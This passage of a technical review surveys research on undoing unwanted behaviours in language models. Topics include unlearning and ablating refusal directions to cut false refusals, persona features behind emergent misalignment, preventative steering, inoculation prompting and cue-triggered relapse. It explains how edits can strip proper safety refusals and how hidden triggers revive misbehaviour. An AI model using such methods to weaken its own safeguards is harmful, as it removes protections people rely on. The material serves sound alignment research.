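| Last stage | 2.9 | 0.7 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, refusals were hardest to unlearn when the model had only just learned them. In Qwen2.5 14B, gradient ascent even made recently learned refusals more likely on average. This is surprising because work on retraining suggests that late learning should be easier to displace. The results may differ because gradient ascent and retraining change the weights in different ways. Slower unlearning also often did less damage to the model's other abilities.

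The order of training affects unlearning even in linear models. Yu and colleagues proved that if two such models learn the same data in different orders, gradient ascent on the same examples can make their predictions diverge exponentially. For example, a difference of 0.01 that grows by 20 per cent at each step reaches 0.38 after 20 steps. At most one of the models can then match a model trained without the unwanted data. The proof covers methods that use only the data to be forgotten and don't take the model's training history into account. It doesn't rule out methods such as SISA, which prepare for removal during training.

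### Narrow unlearning with broad effects

Unlearning can spread beyond its target, just as learning can. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) used NPO to remove refusals on one subject and measured refusals on others. The table gives the percentage of requests that Mistral 7B refused. For the last column, the researchers also trained the model on refusals from other subjects and on ordinary helpful answers, to limit the side effects.

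| Requests | Before | Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned, with examples to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 69.5 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 | 94 |
| Harmless but dangerous-sounding | 42 | 44.5 | 34.5 | 38 |

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals also weakened safety refusals, but it didn't reduce false refusals. Unlearning safety refusals had much wider effects, including a large drop in refusals about bias. The added examples fully restored cybersecurity refusals but only partly restored those about bias. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a check of its abilities would have missed the side effects.

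The spread matched the overlap between subjects inside the original model. The model's internal pattern for safety was similar to its activity on all the other subjects, while its pattern for cybersecurity was most similar to its activity on safety requests. Some of the spread may therefore be predictable, as with fine-tuning.

Mushtaq and colleagues call these side effects emergent misalignment, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* treats a weaker tendency to refuse harmful requests as a separate problem. The experiment measured only refusals, so it doesn't show that the models became hostile or deceptive.

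In one case, researchers changed all of Qwen2.5 7B's weights to make it unlearn its safety refusals. Its refusal rate fell from 51.5 to 10.5 per cent on harmless requests, but also from 93 to 13 per cent on cybersecurity requests. A more careful approach would be to unlearn only refusals of harmless requests and train the model to keep refusing similar harmful ones. Even this could have side effects, because a model's internal representations of the two kinds of request overlap heavily.

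## Can the response be removed by editing internal representations?

Editing a network's internal activity can weaken a fear-like response, but it rarely removes the whole response without affecting other behavior. In several language models, removing one direction from the internal activity reduced false refusals with little loss of general ability, but many false refusals remained. Some versions of the method also weakened the refusal of harmful requests. Other methods work during fine-tuning, to stop a narrowly trained behavior from generalizing. Researchers have tested those mainly on emergent misalignment, so the results are more informative about how a response spreads than about avoidance.

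### Finding a direction and removing it

To find a direction for avoidance, a researcher can compare a network's average activity on two sets of inputs, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did to find their emotion vectors:

direction = average activity on avoided inputs − average activity on accepted inputs

Dividing this by its own length gives a vector r with a length of 1. The researcher can then remove the direction from any activity h:

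new h = h − (h · r) × r

The term h · r measures how far h extends along r. To calculate it, the researcher multiplies the matching numbers in h and r and adds the results.

Suppose the household robot's activity consists of only two numbers. They average 5 and 6 for kitchens it avoids, and 2 and 2 for rooms it enters. Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). If a new kitchen produces the activity h = (7, 1), then h · r = (7 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) = 5. Subtracting 5r = (3, 4) from h leaves (4, −3), which has no component along r.

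The same edit moves both original averages to (0.32, −0.24), so later layers can no longer use the average difference between the two groups. It also erases anything else that varies along that line. If a glowing hot plate also shifts the activity along it, the robot loses part of a useful warning.

Unlike steering, removal doesn't require anyone to choose an amount, because it always brings the component along r to zero.

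A developer can remove a direction r while the model runs, which leaves the weights unchanged, or build the removal into the weights. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total. Changing the weights so that no layer can add anything along r to this total has the same effect as removing r at every layer. The edited model needs no extra computation, and the edit remains when the model is restarted.

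### Removing false refusals

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this method on overgeneralised avoidance in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*. They worked with five chat models that refused harmless questions, such as how to kill the lights in a room. To find the directions, they used 128 harmful requests, 128 plainly harmless ones, and 128 harmless ones that sounded dangerous. They calculated a difference at each layer and kept the one whose removal most reduced the probability that a reply would open with words such as "Sorry".

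After the simple difference was removed, Llama 2 7B answered all the harmless requests that sounded dangerous in the main test, up from 14.8 per cent, but it also answered 46.1 per cent of harmful requests, up from 2.3 per cent. The directions for false and proper refusals overlapped, so removing one also removed much of the other.

Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted the overlap before making the edit:

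adjusted direction = w − λ × (w · v) × v

Here w is the false-refusal direction, v is the unit-length proper-refusal direction, and λ sets how much of their overlap to remove. If w is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), setting λ to 1 gives (0, 4), which is perpendicular to v. Removing this adjusted direction leaves the component along v intact. The table gives the percentage of requests each model answered before and after the edit, with λ set to 1.

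| Model | Dangerous-sounding but harmless (main test) | Dangerous-sounding but harmless (XSTest) | Harmful (JailbreakBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9 → 74.2 | 56.1 → 57.6 | 5 → 5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3 → 47.6 | 86.4 → 93.9 | 4 → 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8 → 65.6 | 13.6 → 42.4 | 3 → 5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.5 → 26.7 | 24.3 → 34.8 | 2 → 4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.7 → 30.5 | 40.9 → 51.5 | 5 → 5 |

The direction came from the same collection of requests as the main test, so the results on XSTest better indicate how well the treatment works on other requests. Gains on XSTest ranged from 1.5 to 28.8 percentage points. Scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most 1.1 points.

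The treatment was therefore fairly selective but far from complete, since the two largest models still refused about seven in ten of the harmless requests in the main test. The researchers counted any reply to a harmless request as an answer unless it opened with a stock refusal, so some of the answers may have been unhelpful in other ways.

Lowering λ makes the edit stronger and less selective. When asked how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, Llama 2 7B refused with λ at 1. At 0.8 it offered to help but warned that the procedure could harm the health of the fish, and at 0.6 it gave plain instructions. Lower settings also made the models answer harmful requests more often, so the edit can weaken proper safeguards whether or not the person using it intends that.

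### Why one direction may not be enough

Later methods adapt the intervention to the request or the task. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) retrains the weights of a single layer, using a refusal direction to set the size of the change for each request. It learns from the model's internal activity, so it doesn't need a full set of written answers.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, examined why a general refusal direction works poorly for correcting false refusals. They gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas or judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" When the model wrongly refused, its internal activity was still close to that on similar tasks it completed. The small difference between refused and completed tasks pointed in a different direction for each type of task.

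The false-refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.41 to the general direction for refusing harmful requests, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The researchers then compared removing that general direction with steering the model separately for each task.

| Treatment | False refusals (per cent) | Refusals of harmful requests (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the general refusal direction | 55 → 25 | 65 → 20 |
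| Steer separately for each task | 55 → 0 | 65 → 30 |

Task-specific steering eliminated the false refusals in this test, but it also removed more than half of the proper ones. The comparison is biased against single directions, because Maskey and colleagues derived the general direction from harmful requests and skipped a step that Wang and colleagues had included, subtracting an overlap. The evidence is also thin, because the main data contained 48 false refusals, all from two tasks, and Maskey and colleagues ran each test once.

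They also looked for a single component that caused the refusals. They replaced the output of individual attention heads (parts of a layer that carry information between words) with the output from a prompt the model had answered. The most effective replacements reversed only 3 of 49 false refusals, so the response seems to depend on many parts of the network. Similarly, a robot that avoids kitchens might have one internal pattern for refusing to fetch cups and another for refusing to mop the floor, so an edit based on cups might leave it unwilling to mop.

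### A character that controls broad misbehaviour

One direction can have a much wider influence on emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad code or bad advice in nine fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad examples made the model misbehave more broadly. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as strongly.

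The researchers also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers without showing it any examples of them. In Schulz and Scheuber's terms, the model acquired the state through consequences, as the robot did when it was burned, but the consequence was a reward for bad behaviour rather than a punishment.

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks activity down into a few active components from a very large set, in this case 2.1 million. Each component, or feature, has its own direction. The search had four steps:

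1. The researchers recorded how active each feature was on 44 test prompts, before and after the harmful fine-tuning.
2. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They steered the model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misbehaviour while leaving at least 90 per cent of answers coherent.
4. They read the texts that activated those ten features most, to work out what each represented.

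The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona", responded to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Several other features represented sarcasm. The team suggests that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens those who would give it. The misbehaviour then spreads because these characters also behave badly in other ways. A timid character could spread avoidance in the same way, but the team did not look for one.

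The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. It became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero for misalignment. The model began to misbehave when a quarter of the health advice or three-quarters of the code was bad.

A small amount of ordinary fine-tuning then restored good behaviour. After 35 steps of fine-tuning on secure code, in batches of four examples, the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code had a misalignment score of 0.1 per cent. The paper gives the number of secure-code examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, but 35 batches of four would be 140. Fine-tuning on good health advice for the same number of steps reduced the score to 0.5 per cent.

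The repair was less complete than it appears from those scores. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so training in another field had suppressed the wider misbehaviour more than it suppressed the habit of writing insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues later found that, after similar retraining, GPT-4o models could misbehave again when a prompt resembled the insecure-code examples.

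Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models with publicly available weights. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in well-behaved models and brought misaligned ones back almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found many stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the idea that the characters exist in the model before any harmful fine-tuning, because its method finds the relevant directions at that stage.

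But developers can't assume that removing a direction found in one misaligned model will fix another. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), removing a model's own misalignment direction reduced the bad behaviour it had learned from medical advice, while removing a direction taken from a copy trained on insecure code made that behaviour worse.

### Steering after training and during it

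Anthropic's persona vectors represent character traits as differences in a model's average internal activity. To get an "evil" vector, researchers ask the model the same questions with instructions to be evil and with instructions to be helpful. They keep the answers that followed the instructions, then subtract the model's average activity during the helpful answers from its average during the evil ones.

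A developer can subtract this vector whenever the finished model runs, which suppresses the trait but leaves whatever produced it in the fine-tuned weights. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, the model then doesn't need to change in that direction to fit its training data.

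Suppose a model starts with an activity of 0 along the evil direction, and the bad examples are easiest to produce when that activity is 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce the 5. If the training program instead steers the model by adding the 5, the weights don't need to change to produce it, and the activity returns to about 0 when the steering stops.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5 7B in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned the model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers in each of four fields. The table gives the percentage of the model's answers that were harmful, with and without the evil vector applied during training.

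| Training data | General questions, ordinary training | General questions, with vector | Same field, ordinary training | Same field, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

The vector cut broad misalignment by an average of 97 per cent. Kaczér and colleagues contrast this with a reduction of about 85 per cent that the OpenAI team achieved by steering finished models, but the two studies used different models and tests. The vector also stopped the model from fully learning the narrow lesson in three of the four fields. That is acceptable when the lesson is to give bad legal advice, but the robot's makers want it to keep avoiding hot plates. A method that prevented its fear of kitchens by also weakening that lesson might leave it less careful at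 the stove.

Preventative steering failed in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a small model's accuracy on maths problems from 66 to 91 per cent. When a weak steering vector for evil was added during training, accuracy stayed at 66 per cent, and with a stronger one it fell to 38 per cent. This is probably because the model learns from its own attempts, which the vector makes worse.

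Ordinary examples did about as well as the vector in preventing the spread. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in an extra 5 per cent of good answers, choosing those to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than a well-behaved model did. Broad misalignment fell by 94 per cent on average, and the models still learned the narrow task and the maths. However, Dubiński and colleagues' results on mixed training data are a reason to check such models for misbehaviour that appears only with a particular cue.

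### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, developed by Casademunt and colleagues, removes an unwanted direction from the model's internal activity throughout training. The model can't use that concept to reduce its loss, and the gradients can't strengthen it, so the model has to learn to fit the examples another way. If the robot's makers removed a "kitchen" direction while the network trained on the burn, the network would have to rely on other features, such as the glow of the hot plate.

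Concept ablation has had mixed results in independent tests. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used it against the lasting bias that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activity, and found only a modest reduction. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared it with several other methods in nine experiments, each with one trait that the model should learn and another that it should not. On average, concept ablation balanced the two less well than the best alternatives.

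It also requires someone to identify the unwanted concept beforehand, and the model can't use that concept for anything else during training. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an alternative that finds the concept's direction from the change in the weights, without labels, and edits the gradients instead of the activity, so the concept remains available. The robot could then still recognise a kitchen without learning to treat it as a sign of danger.

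### Naming the trait in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting has the same aim as preventative steering but uses a written instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers in capitalised Spanish. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

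The same approach reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training data: insecure code, answers that cheat on a task, and odd but harmless tastes in art and music. All three sets made the model misbehave broadly when used without the instruction. Adding it during training nearly eliminated this misbehaviour in tests that left the instruction out, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour each set taught.

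They attribute this to the instruction making the examples less surprising. If an instruction to be evil already makes the model likely to write insecure code, training on that code should change its general behaviour less. A control instruction with similar wording that didn't mention the flaws in the code had no such effect, so the meaning of the instruction matters. The explanation also fits Sun and colleagues' finding that a surprising word spread less when the training text led up to it gradually.

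The benefit varies widely. Riché and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in production reinforcement-learning training. In Qwen2.5 7B, Kaczér and colleagues found that it lowered misalignment only from 25.3 to 16.5 per cent after legal training, and from 19.8 to 9.8 per cent after medical training.

Newer variants have not clearly replaced inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to an earlier stage of training. In one comparison, this reduced misalignment from 49 to 21 per cent in the field of the risky advice and from 41 to 17 per cent elsewhere. Inoculation prompting did better within that field and about equally well outside it. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), mixing in examples of a model's reports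 about itself worked better than inoculation prompting in a test on GPT-4.1, but at the strongest setting it required 50 per cent more training data.

An inoculated model may also have learned the trait and tied it to the instruction. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) notes that using the training instruction again, or a paraphrase of it, can bring the misalignment back. Riché and colleagues found that even the opposite instruction, "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", could bring it back, as could a harmless remark about good and evil. Like the lamps in the robot's clinic, the instruction then acts as a cue that determines which behaviour appears.

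The proposed remedy replaces the instruction with an inoculation adapter, a small set of extra weights. The developer trains the adapter on the unwanted trait alone, freezes it, attaches it during the main training, and then deletes it. The simplest version left no new hidden triggers in three experiments where inoculation prompting had left several, and an automated search for harmful prompts also found none. It suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly on average, but the model also learned less of the wanted one. The uncertainty ranges were wide, so the size of its advantage is unclear.

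Inoculation might help the robot if its makers prepared for the accident. They could attach an adapter that makes it avoid all kitchens, train it on the record of the burn, and then delete the adapter, hoping that the remaining weights had learned only about hot plates. They would have to use recorded experience, because a robot that avoids all kitchens during reinforcement learning would collect no evidence about the safe ones. Riché and colleagues mention a related problem, that inoculation prompts can push a model's exploration towards the unwanted behaviour.

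### Can later training undo an edit?

Further training can undo an edit even when it is built into the weights. Later gradient steps can make the layers write along the removed direction again, or produce the same response through a different one. The experiments on false refusals measured the models right after the edit, so they don't show how quickly this happens.

The closest evidence comes from a different defence, which penalises a model during fine-tuning for moving away from its original answers. In tests by Kaczér and colleagues, this penalty prevented most emergent misalignment, but they cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which the misalignment appeared after a little more training without the penalty. The narrow training had apparently left the model close to general misalignment. Edits to directions could fail in the same way, so the robot's makers would need to retest it in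 ordinary kitchens and near hot stoves after every later update.
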